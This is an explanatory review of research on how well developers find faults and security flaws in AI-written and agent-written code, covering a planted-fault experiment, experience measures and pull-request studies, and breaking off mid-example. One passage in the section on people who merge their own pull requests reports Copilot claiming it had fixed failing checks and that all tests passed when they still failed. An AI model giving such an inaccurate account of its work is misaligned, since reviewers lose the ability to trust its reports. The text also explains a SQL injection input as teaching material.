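Oertel and colleagues used a crossover design, in which every participant works under every condition, so they could compare each person's results on generated code with the same person's results on self-written code. With a separate group for each condition, a few strong programmers in one group could have produced a difference by themselves. The three conditions had to use different tasks, because people who had already solved a task would find it easier the second time. To stop an easy task from favouring one condition, the researchers used all six ways of matching the tasks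 to the conditions and randomised the order.

Participants didn't know they would later have to search for faults. The researchers told them the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expected a test might have studied the code unusually closely. Both methods a participant produced had to pass the researchers' tests before the experimenter planted four faults in each by hand. The unseen method came from a widely used Java library for the line-break task and from a language model for the other two tasks. It had five faults, so that participants couldn't rely on a fixed number. During the search, participants had the task description and an example of the method in use, but no other tools or resources.

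### Five kinds of planted fault

Every faulty version still compiled, because the researchers wanted to test how well people understood the logic, not how well they knew Java's syntax. To see what the five kinds of fault look like, suppose the invoice task asked for a method that gives every tenth item free, takes 10% off for businesses, and takes 5% off for other customers who spend more than €500:

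```java
double total(CustomerType type, int items, double price) {
    int paid = items - items / 10;
    double sum = paid * price;
    if (type == CustomerType.BUSINESS) {
        sum = sum * 0.90;
    } else if (sum > 500) {
        sum = sum * 0.95;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

`CustomerType` is an enumeration, a fixed list of allowed values, in this case `BUSINESS` and `PRIVATE`. Each kind of fault takes only a small change:

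| Kind of fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | `items / 10` becomes `items / 11` | Only every eleventh item is free |
| Altered condition | `sum > 500` becomes `!(sum > 500)` | Small private orders get the 5% discount and large ones don't |
| Altered arithmetic | `items - items / 10` becomes `items + items / 10` | Customers pay for extra items instead of getting some free |
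| Exchanged enumeration value | `BUSINESS` becomes `PRIVATE` | Private customers get the business discount |
| Altered control flow | `else if` becomes `if` | Large business orders get both discounts |

A reviewer can easily miss the control-flow fault because it changes the bill only for some orders. A business that orders 20 items at €10 pays for 18 of them, and after the 10% discount the bill is €162 with or without the fault. For 100 items the bill should be €810, but the faulty method also applies the 5% discount and returns €769.50.

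None of these faults omits a whole requirement, and omissions are often harder to notice than explicit mistakes. Participants in this experiment also knew that the code contained faults. For both reasons, the results may overstate how many of an agent's mistakes people would find in ordinary review.

### What participants found

| | Self-written | Generated with the assistant | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
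| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per fault found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Share of found faults credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The estimated times come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and differences between participants. Finding a fault took 2.68 times as long in unseen code as in self-written code, though one sentence in the paper reverses this comparison. The gap between self-written and generated code was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

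Seconds per fault is an awkward measure of reviewing because it favours quick searches, even incomplete ones. A reviewer who finds two of four faults in 60 seconds averages 30 seconds per fault, while one who finds all four in 160 seconds averages 40, but a team would usually prefer the second reviewer. In this experiment, the share of faults found differed in the same direction as the time per fault. The extra fault in the unseen method probably made the time gap look slightly smaller than it was, since participants' reading time was spread over five faults instead of four.

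Participants were worse at telling faulty code from correct code when the code was unfamiliar. They found fewer faults, and 17 of their 134 markings were wrong, compared with 3 of 127 in self-written code. Greater reluctance to mark unfamiliar code probably doesn't explain the low detection rate, because it would have reduced wrong markings too. These figures for wrong markings are shares of all markings, not false alarm rates, so they aren't enough to calculate d′.

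The assistant still saved time overall. Participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to write a method alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant, and searching the generated method for faults took only half a minute longer than searching the self-written one. However, they missed 28 of 140 faults in generated code, compared with 16 of 140 in self-written code.

Participants also differed in how well they knew their generated code. In an exploratory analysis, they took longer per fault if they had kept more of the model's lines or copied more of the task description into their prompts, and especially if they had done both. Weaker programmers may copy more, so the copying may not have caused the slower search. But ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one reported stopping once the tests passed.

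### Remembering code and understanding it

Much of the advantage of having written the code came from memory. Participants said they noticed about 74 of the 124 faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with about 38 of 112 in generated code. That difference of about 36 could account for all 12 additional faults they found in their own code.

Memory helped because the experimenter planted the faults by changing correct methods that participants had written or accepted, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the change. A developer's own mistakes are in the code from the start, so if a developer misunderstands the discount rule while writing the invoice method, the faulty code will match what they remember. An agent's mistakes are also already there when the developer first sees the code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people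 notice later changes to code they wrote, such as changes an agent makes, but much weaker evidence that they would find their own errors.

Understanding probably helped as well. Five participants said that errors they had made while programming showed them where to look. Before the search began, participants rated their understanding of each solution they had produced from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. In the assertion study, by contrast, confidence did not predict accuracy. Even so, 17 of the 33 participants who gave ratings gave the generated code the top rating.

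### The closest match to an agent's pull request

The unseen method is the closest match to reviewing a colleague's agent-written pull request, because the reviewer has a description of the change but took no part in producing it. Its detection rate of 66.9% is therefore more relevant here than the 80% for generated code. But that rate comes from a single method with a complete description, and a real change may be much larger and less clearly described. A reviewer at work can also run the code and its tests.

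The developer who instructs an agent is often the only reviewer of its code, and probably falls between the generated and unseen conditions. This developer knows the request, as participants did when they used the assistant. But those participants had to put the assistant's code into the program themselves and often repair it, while an agent edits and tests the files on its own, so the developer may know less about the result.

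### Years of experience and proficiency

Before the tasks, participants gave their years of professional programming, with part-time work counting half, and rated their general programming proficiency from 1 to 5. The statistical model includes both, along with the condition, the task and several other variables:

log(seconds per fault) = … + 0.052 × years − 0.467 × proficiency

The model predicts the logarithm of the time per fault, so each additional year multiplies the time by e^0.052 (about 1.05), a 5% increase. Each additional point of proficiency multiplies it by e^−0.467 (about 0.63), a 37% decrease.

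Suppose two people rate their proficiency at 3, one with two years' experience and the other with twelve. If the first takes 41.6 seconds per fault, the model predicts about 1.7 times as long for the second, or 70 seconds. If the second person's rating were 4, the prediction would fall to 44 seconds, nearly offsetting the effect of the ten extra years of experience.

The coefficient for years of experience compares people with the same proficiency rating, so it does not show that veterans are worse reviewers overall. Experience presumably helps mostly by making people better programmers, and a comparison at equal proficiency leaves that benefit out.

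*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes this mistake, which epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy. Researchers often print all of a model's coefficients in one table, and readers take each as the full effect of its variable. But if one variable affects the outcome partly through another, as experience does through proficiency, adjusting for the second leaves that part of the effect out of the first one's coefficient. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model.

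The overall effect of experience depends on how quickly proficiency grows. If people gain one point every five years, ten more years add two points and multiply the time per fault by e^(0.52 − 0.934), or about 0.66, so the more experienced person needs about a third less time. If people gain a point only every nine years, the effects of years and proficiency cancel out. If they gain points more slowly than that, the more experienced person would take longer. Oertel and colleagues included proficiency in both of their models that contain years of experience, so neither gives the overall effect.

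Each extra point of Java proficiency went with 14% more time per fault, although this was not statistically significant. Knowing Java surely doesn't make it harder to find faults in Java code. General and Java proficiency tend to go together, and the model estimates each one's coefficient while holding the other fixed, so either coefficient can look odd when read separately.

There is still the question of why, among people with the same rating, those with more years took longer. Some possible reasons have nothing to do with becoming worse at review:

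- Experienced developers may have checked more thoroughly. Participants didn't know how many faults there were, and time spent looking for another one raises the seconds per fault.
- Someone who gives themselves a 3 after twelve years may have learned more slowly than someone who does so after two.
- People may count their years towards their rating, in which case a veteran's 4 could represent the same skill as a junior's 3.

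*Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) reports that developers with more years of experience rated their expertise higher in two samples, but not in a third sample chosen for its long experience. The researchers also asked developers to rate their Java expertise twice, first on a bare scale and then with a description of each level. The experienced group rated themselves higher the second time, while a sample of active Java developers barely changed their ratings. If experienced developers underrate themselves on a bare scale like the one in the fault-finding experiment, then a veteran is a better programmer than a junior with the same rating, which should have made veterans look faster in that experiment, not slower.

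Some people may also slow down. In the same survey, a 66-year-old software architect reported still getting good results but taking much longer than before. Of the 205 developers who answered a question about declining performance, 41.5% had seen it in themselves or their colleagues. They blamed lost motivation and changes at work more often than age.

The coefficient for years is also less secure than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. In a second model, limited to self-written and generated code and including participants' ratings of their understanding, it fell to about 3% a year and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). The coefficient for proficiency hardly changed, at 34% less time per point. With only 35 participants, a few developers with long careers could strongly influence the coefficient for years.

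### Proficiency in other studies

Other studies also find that self-rated proficiency predicts performance better than years of experience, and they avoid the complication of putting both in one model. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, 44 students answered questions about eight short pieces of Java code. Years of Java experience predicted neither accuracy nor speed. Students whose self-rating relative to their classmates was one standard deviation higher had about 1.4 times the odds of correctly explaining what the code did or giving its output. The rating did not predict performance on questions about syntax.

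Peitek and colleagues found the same contrast in a sample that included professionals. The number of programming languages a person knew correlated with their performance at 0.42, while years of Java experience correlated at only 0.04. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* reports that some earlier experiments found no effect of experience but did find a link with self-estimated Java knowledge.

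These studies measured comprehension, but the fault-finding experiment suggests that the pattern also holds for finding faults, an important part of review. The assertion study may have found no effect of proficiency because its participants varied too little in proficiency, or because proficiency matters less for dense logical conditions than for ordinary code.

In the model, having written the code helped about as much as two extra points on the five-point proficiency scale. Someone rated 3 would find faults in their own method about as quickly as someone rated 5 would in an unfamiliar one. Memory of the original code probably inflates this advantage, and the model assumes that proficiency helps equally in all three conditions. Even so, a team that gives all its reviews to its strongest programmers, regardless of who knows the code, may lose much of the benefit of their skill.

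### Code labelled as written by a model

Reviewers at work often know that an AI wrote the code, which could change how hard they look for faults. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners four Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a language model. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

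The researchers didn't count how many faults participants found, so the study doesn't show whether the label helps people find faults, though its design could have. They also told participants that they would not assess performance. Participants had seven years in the industry on average, but the statistical analysis didn't include experience, so the study doesn't compare more and less experienced reviewers.

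The interviews do suggest how a label could affect detection. Twelve of the 32 participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected problems with style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic more carefully. If people review as they say they do, the first group would be more likely to miss a planted fault such as a wrong variable in a calculation.

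*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. Its 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was complex, and whether the label named a human or an AI as the source. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. If this holds for agents' pull requests, telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code won't by itself make them catch more faults, but keeping the code simple might.

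A larger experiment also found no effect of an AI label, though it measured reviewers' opinions of the code, not whether they found the bugs. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Disclosing that the author had used AI changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments. Almost all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the result may not hold where AI is less familiar.

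Engineers gave the same code higher marks for quality, readability and security when it appeared to come from a principal engineer instead of a junior one. Senior reviewers were not clearly less influenced by the author's title than junior reviewers. Butler and colleagues did not report how many bugs the engineers found, but some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

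## Experience and the detection of security flaws

Each fault in the planted-fault experiment gave a wrong result for some ordinary input, so running the program with that input would expose it. A security flaw, or vulnerability, can leave every ordinary result correct. SQL injection is a well-known example. Many programs look up data by sending a database a command in a language called SQL. This Java code looks up an employee's level from an ID that the user types in:

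```java
String query =
    "SELECT level FROM employees WHERE id = '" + id + "'";
ResultSet rows = statement.executeQuery(query);
```

For the ID `E17`, the program asks for the level of employee E17 and gets the right answer. But an attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the `x` ends the ID early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

```sql
SELECT level FROM employees WHERE id = 'x' OR '1'='1'
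```

Since `'1'='1'` is always true, the condition holds for every employee, and the database returns all their levels. In a badly written login form, the same trick can let someone log in without a password. A safe version puts a placeholder in the command and passes the ID separately, so the database never treats the ID as an instruction.

The unsafe version passes tests with real IDs and with IDs that don't exist. The flaw shows only when somebody enters a quotation mark. To find it, a reviewer has to consider what a hostile user might type, which years of ordinary programming don't necessarily teach.

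### Reviewers of human-written code

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to search by hand for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These included SQL injection, cross-site scripting (a page runs text from one user as code in another user's browser), and cross-site request forgery (another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended). No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. With 30 people, a correlation between experience and success would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

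Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some may have found more real ones because they were quicker to report problems, not because they were better reviewers.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite this experiment as a sign that manual security review catches relatively little. In their own online experiment, 146 participants reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years' professional experience. The researchers told them the study was about code review and didn't mention security.

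The researchers randomly assigned 80 participants to a version with an SQL injection much like the one above, and the other 66 to a version that accepted a negative quantity, which a user could exploit. For example, if a program subtracts the days requested from an employee's holiday balance, a request for −5 days adds five. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

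| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Some participants evidently knew enough to find the SQL injection but hadn't been looking for it. Of the 28 who had missed it, 13 found it after the warning. However, no one reviewed the code again without a warning, so rereading alone may explain part of the improvement.

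Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who found the vulnerability in either the first or the second review. Two habits did predict success in the first review. The odds of finding the vulnerability were about 2.6 times as high for each step on the scale of how often participants reviewed code, and about 2.9 times as high for each step on the scale of how actively they considered vulnerabilities while programming. Both estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for review frequency runs from about 1.2 to 5.9. Participants described their security habits after the first review, so those who had just spotted a vulnerability may have rated themselves more highly.

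As in the planted-fault experiment, the coefficient for years of experience leaves out any benefit that comes through other variables in the model, such as reviewing code more often as a career progresses.

Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug in the code, and 76 participants found it. They were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability. Skill at finding ordinary bugs may therefore be of little help in finding vulnerabilities, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial link between the two.

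### Writing secure code with an AI assistant

In most experiments on AI and security, participants write code and researchers count the flaws in what they submit. These counts are only indirect evidence about detection, because a secure submission may mean either that the developer caught the model's mistake or that the model made none.

In an influential 2022 experiment, Perry and colleagues studied 47 students and professionals, some of whom used an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* that participants with security experience were less likely to trust and reuse the assistant's output.

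Even then, AI assistance did not always make code less secure. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), 25 participants worked with and without GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Solutions written with Copilot were more secure on the harder problem, and there was no difference on the easier one. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models behind these assistants have changed so much.

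Zare and Assal (2026) compared novice and experienced developers with and without Copilot in *GitHub Copilot and Code Security*. Copilot generally had no effect on code security for either group, according to Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Because this finding is about Copilot's effect, it doesn't show whether experienced developers wrote safer code than novices or were better at spotting flaws in Copilot's suggestions.

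Jost and colleagues tested the effect of experience more directly. They asked 159 freelance developers to build part of a web application in Python and told all of them to pay attention to security. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The researchers gave each working submission one point for each of five kinds of vulnerability it avoided.

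The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, and the differences were not statistically significant. More experienced programmers scored higher, but the correlation between years of experience and score was only 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation. In the paper's full model, an increase of one standard deviation in experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 1.43 according to the text but by 1.23 according to the table.

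Developers with security experience averaged 1.95 points and those without it averaged 2.20, but the difference was not significant. The measure of experience was crude, because a single course or some spare-time work was enough to count. Someone could have taken a course on encryption without learning how to prevent forged requests, and more than 90% of submissions in every group were vulnerable to these.

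Eleven of the developers who used Gemini said they relied on their knowledge or experience to check its output, so checking may explain some of the advantage of experienced programmers. But the researchers saw only the submitted code, not how it was produced, and their model estimates a single effect of experience for all three groups, so it is also possible that experienced programmers simply wrote safer code themselves.

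In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to measuring detection by asking developers to judge their finished work. Each of the 44 professionals completed one Java task with Copilot (running GPT-4o) and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. A program that accepts any certificate, the digital document that proves a server's identity, can still connect successfully in a test, but it lets an attacker pose as the server and read everything the user sends.

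Copilot helped participants write working code but did not significantly improve its security. Many participants did not recognise that their final code was insecure, even though they knew the researchers would assess security. Only two explicitly considered security in their prompts. All participants had at least a year's experience with Java, so knowing the language isn't enough to recognise these flaws.

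### Looking for flaws in an agent's code

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug. None of the tasks mentioned security. All the engineers had just discussed security in an interview, but none mentioned it in their first prompt, and an unstated security problem came to light in only two of the 14 sessions.

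One of the two engineers had about a year and a half of professional experience. The task was to build a function that updates a user's profile from a request containing a user ID, a display name and a short biography. The agent's code trusted the ID in the request instead of checking who was logged in, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The engineer noticed the problem immediately, while more senior engineers missed critical flaws.

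This flaw is hard to catch by comparing the code with the task description, because the code followed the description, which said that the request would contain the user ID. To see the problem, the engineer had to think of the unwritten requirement that users may edit only their own profiles.

The other engineer, who had three years' experience, fixed a bug with the agent and then asked it whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised the possibility of attacks that overload a service with requests, which the engineer admitted not having thought of. Asking was a useful habit, but the engineer did not find the problem by reading the code.

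Bappy and colleagues grouped the engineers by whether they had entered the profession before, during or after the spread of AI tools, and found that these groupings did not reliably predict success. One of six engineers in the earliest group uncovered a problem, compared with one of four in the middle group and none of four in the latest. The groups were far too small to reveal even a large difference, and the engineers worked on different tasks. None had more than five years' experience, so the sessions provide almost no evidence about veterans.

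The researchers credit the two successes to specific security knowledge and habits of checking. That explanation fits both cases, but they formed it after seeing who had succeeded. In the interviews, engineers with more years of experience tended to name vulnerability types more precisely, but this didn't reliably help them find flaws during the task. As in the holiday-system experiment, people may know about a flaw without thinking to look for it.

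Security reminders can also help developers who use AI-written code. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often trusted insecure suggestions in manipulated ChatGPT answers, such as using the outdated MD5 method to hash data. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the developers' use of insecure code.

Asking a model to look for flaws may make up for some of the knowledge a reviewer lacks. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) took 48 files containing 56 confirmed vulnerabilities from developers' conversations with GPT models. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each detected between 44 and 46 of the vulnerabilities when asked to find the security problems. But the researchers had found the files with static scanners, programs that search code for known dangerous patterns. Models may do less well on flaws that depend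 on a service's rules, such as whether one user may edit another's profile, unless somebody tells them the rules. Belozerov and colleagues also warn that a model can be confidently wrong, and a developer who knows little about security will struggle to tell when it is.

### General experience or security knowledge

The best evidence that specific knowledge matters is that reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment found the SQL injection three times as often as the other flaw. The two groups of reviewers had similar backgrounds, and both flaws came from a failure to check user input. When asked why they had found the SQL injection, 18 participants said it was common or easy to notice, and 13 mentioned earlier experience with it. Taking security courses, keeping up with security news and being familiar with vulnerabilities were each associated with finding the SQL injection when the researchers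 tested them separately, but none was significant in the full model.

Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. The SQL injection is visible in a suspicious line of code, while the other flaw is a missing check, and reviewers often overlook omissions.

Among the freelancers, by contrast, general experience predicted more secure code and security experience did not. But they had to build a working application as well as avoid flaws, and general programming skill probably helps more with that than with reviewing somebody else's code. The broad measure of security experience also made it hard to detect any benefit from knowing about a particular attack.

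Knowing the relevant attack and remembering to look for it appear to be better predictors of finding a security flaw than years of experience. The evidence is reasonably good for human-written code, but for agents' code it comes largely from two engineers. Experience may still help indirectly, by giving developers more chances to review code and learn about attacks. But a team that needs someone to check an agent's login code has better reason to choose a developer who knows how attackers get past logins than the one who has been programming longest.

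## How less and more experienced people check and submit agent-written code

If experience makes people better at checking an agent's work, experienced developers should submit pull requests with fewer problems left for others to find. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference on GitHub in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*. They define vibe coding as directing an agent in plain language and then checking the code it writes.

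The researchers used the collection of pull requests described in *AIDev* (2026), which covers five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. After removing accounts that belonged to agents and other bots, they had 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people. They scored each person's experience and split the group into a less experienced half (860 people) and a more experienced half (859 people).

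| | Less experienced half compared with the other half | One type of task (less vs more experienced) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per pull request | 2.15 times as many | New features: 4.20 vs 1.58 |
| Files changed per pull request | 1.47 times as many | Style changes: 70.35 vs 24.29 |
| Acceptance rate | 31% lower | Documentation: 75.39% vs 93.06% |
| Review comments per pull request | 4.52 times as many | Routine maintenance: 0.86 vs 0.13 |
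| Time from creation to merge | 5.16 times as long | Routine maintenance: 2.83 vs 0.61 days |

Asdaque and colleagues conclude that less experienced people generate more code and leave more of the checking to reviewers. The figures fit that conclusion, but some of the gaps are less dramatic than they look. In routine maintenance, even the less experienced half averaged less than one comment per pull request. The time to merge includes nights and weekends when nobody was reviewing, and it excludes rejected pull requests. The paper doesn't give the two overall acceptance rates, so it's unclear whether the 31% difference is relative or in percentage points. For documentation, the gap was about 18 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms.

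### A pull request held up by timeouts

Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 most-commented new-feature pull requests from the less experienced half to find out what went wrong. One added support for Meta AI's Perception Encoder model to software from Roboflow, a computer vision company. According to Roboflow's *Calculate Perception Encoder Embeddings in Workflows*, the model calculates embeddings for text and images. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a program can compare to measure how similar two items are.

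The developer's main difficulty was that the project's automated tests kept running out of time. Like many projects, this one built and tested every submitted change on its own servers, a practice called continuous integration. The developer repeatedly adjusted the time limits, submitted another commit and waited for the result. Asdaque and colleagues think the developer probably couldn't recreate the test environment on their own computer.

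Each attempt added a commit and kept the pull request open longer, so one awkward test environment can raise several of the figures in the table. But those increases are weak evidence of whether the developer could find faults in the agent's code. An experienced developer who also lacked access to the environment might have had to work the same way. Asdaque and colleagues didn't examine similar cases from the more experienced half, so it isn't known whether that group has such trouble less often.

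### What the experience score measures

The score is a person's total number of GitHub commits divided by the age of their account in years. Someone with 1,000 commits on a ten-year-old account scores 100, and so ranks as less experienced than someone with 200 commits on a one-year-old account, who scores 200.

The score measures how active someone has been on GitHub. Asdaque and colleagues acknowledge that it mixes up activity with skill, and that a developer who has done most of their work elsewhere would count as inexperienced. The score also covers a person's whole history, so it may include commits that an agent made in the person's name. If so, someone who began programming recently and uses agents heavily could be placed in the more experienced half.

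Very active users probably also run or help run more of the projects they contribute to, which could affect how quickly their code is merged, whatever its quality.

### People who merge their own pull requests

Asdaque and colleagues did not separate project insiders, who can merge code, from outsiders, who must persuade an insider to merge it. The distinction matters a great deal for agent-written code. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that, in the same collection, submitters had themselves merged 77.5% of the agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6% of those written by people.

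Suppose an insider checks an agent's change, opens a pull request and merges it ten minutes later. GitHub records a quick acceptance with no comments. If an outsider submits the same change, it may wait three days for a maintainer, who may ask two questions before accepting it or reject it because the project doesn't need it. If the more experienced half contains more insiders, this difference alone could give that half a higher acceptance rate, fewer comments and faster merging, even if both halves check code equally well.

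In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) measured the experience of 1,701 developers by the share of a project's closed pull requests that each had written or reviewed, which is closer to a measure of insider status. They called the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral. They excluded anyone who had not submitted a pull request before January 2025, so that using agents couldn't make someone look experienced.

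With this measure, the acceptance gap almost disappeared. Projects accepted 72.8% of core developers' agent-written pull requests and 72.3% of peripheral developers'. But the same person gave the agent its task and merged the result in about 92% of peripheral developers' accepted pull requests, compared with 96% for core developers, so peripheral developers weren't necessarily outsiders. Since people merged their own work in nearly all these cases, the similar acceptance rates are unsurprising and aren't evidence that the code was equally good.

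Cynthia and colleagues' data on automated checks come closer to measuring how carefully people behave. Among developers who merged the work they had assigned, peripheral developers ran no checks on 19.1% of the pull requests they merged, compared with 11.2% for core developers. In one case, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to convert some tests and then pointed out that the project's checks were failing. Copilot replied that it had fixed the problem and all the tests passed, but the checks still failed. After several more attempts, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing.

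Core developers also added their own commits to 28.3% of the agent-written pull requests they accepted, compared with 23.5% for peripheral developers. Both differences suggest that people who know a project well check more carefully. But some projects may have no automated checks to run, and a check can fail for reasons unrelated to the change. A developer may also edit an agent's code for taste rather than to fix a fault.

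### Comments and rejections as evidence

More comments on a pull request don't necessarily mean more work for human reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. Some of the extra comments in the less experienced half may therefore come from authors who noticed a problem and told the agent to fix it. If an author did the same checking before opening the pull request, it would not appear in the comments.

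Who submits the code may also affect how reviewers treat it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review AI-written and human-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, respondents put less emphasis on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. Reviewers who doubt that expertise may ask more questions about the same code. In the earlier Microsoft experiment, engineers gave identical code higher marks when they thought a principal engineer had written it.

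A rejection also doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand, concluded that outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent's performance, because some rejections come from a project's workflow or have no recorded reason. Acceptance rates also differ by agent, averaging about two thirds for Cursor and Claude Code and significantly more for Codex in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Asdaque and colleagues compared the two halves within each type of task but not within each agent, so part of the gap could come from which agents people used.

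Even a perfect comparison of pull requests would give only indirect evidence of how well their authors check code. A clean change may mean that the author caught the agent's mistakes or that the agent made none, as with the secure submissions in the AI-assistant experiments. Experienced people may also get better results by giving the agent smaller tasks or by knowing what a project will accept, which are useful skills but different from finding faults in finished code. The less experienced half's pull requests did touch more files, which gives reviewers more to read and question. A manager planning review time still has reason to take the gaps seriously.

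### What people report about their own checking

GitHub records can't show what people do before they submit code, so Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 54 non-developers with no formal programming training, 54 novices who had taken courses or built small projects, and 54 professionals who wrote, maintained or reviewed code for work or research. Most respondents used ChatGPT, so the answers are largely about AI assistants, though some also used agents.

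Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answer for each group:

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code is often fragile or prone to errors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| It looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
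| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the six statements about code quality, including the first two in the table. On the table's last two statements, non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. These differences were modest, with group membership accounting for about 5% of the variation in prompting again and 7% in giving up.

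Fawzy and colleagues asked how often people check AI-written code before using it. About 45% of professionals answered "always" and about 45% of novices answered "often", while non-developers tended to report checking less often. Yet all three groups had the same median agreement that they test or review code carefully. Perhaps they mean different things by "carefully": a professional may read the code and try unusual inputs, while someone who can't read it may run the program once and look at the screen.

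Fawzy and colleagues describe the pattern as a possible gap between perception and action, in which people at every level know that AI-written code has weaknesses but only some can do much about them. This is plausible and fits the earlier experiment in which marketing and sales professionals missed flaws despite repeated warnings. However, agreeing that AI-written code often has hidden problems is much easier than spotting one, so someone who has only read about them could give the same answer as someone who finds them every week.

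All these answers are self-reported, and professionals may feel more pressure to say that they always check. The group labels were not entirely stable either. Of the 96 respondents whose answers the researchers could compare over about four weeks, 25 chose a different group the second time, usually novice.

Fawzy and colleagues also adjusted for how long people had used AI for coding and how many hours a week they coded with and without it. Group membership then no longer predicted how people checked or debugged. Each step up the scale of hours spent coding without AI was associated with 15% higher odds of checking more often. Coding without AI may not cause the extra checking, because people who like working with code may both code more by hand and check more carefully. As with years of experience in the planted-fault experiment, the adjustment may hide part of the real difference between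 groups, because professionals code much more without AI. The estimate for professionals was too imprecise to rule out a considerable advantage.

### Experienced developers outside their field

Professionals can also end up with code they can't read well. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 developers whose answers they analysed, 24.2% described work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One had lacked the skills to set up deployment pipelines, the automated steps that put software into use, and could now do it. Another had worked only on the back end, the part that runs on servers, and now covered the whole system.

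Of the respondents, 38% had more than 15 years in the industry. The researchers did not break the answers down by experience, so it's unclear how many of the people working outside their field were veterans. The 24.2% also includes people who simply did more work, such as by running a team of agents.

To see how an experienced developer can become a novice reviewer, suppose a back-end developer with 15 years' experience asks an agent to show a product's average rating on the online shop's website. The shop uses React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, which the developer has never learned. The agent writes this:

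```jsx
function Rating({ productId }) {
  const [rating, setRating] = useState(null);
  useEffect(() => {
    fetchRating(productId).then(setRating);
  }, []);
  return <p>{rating}</p>;
}
```

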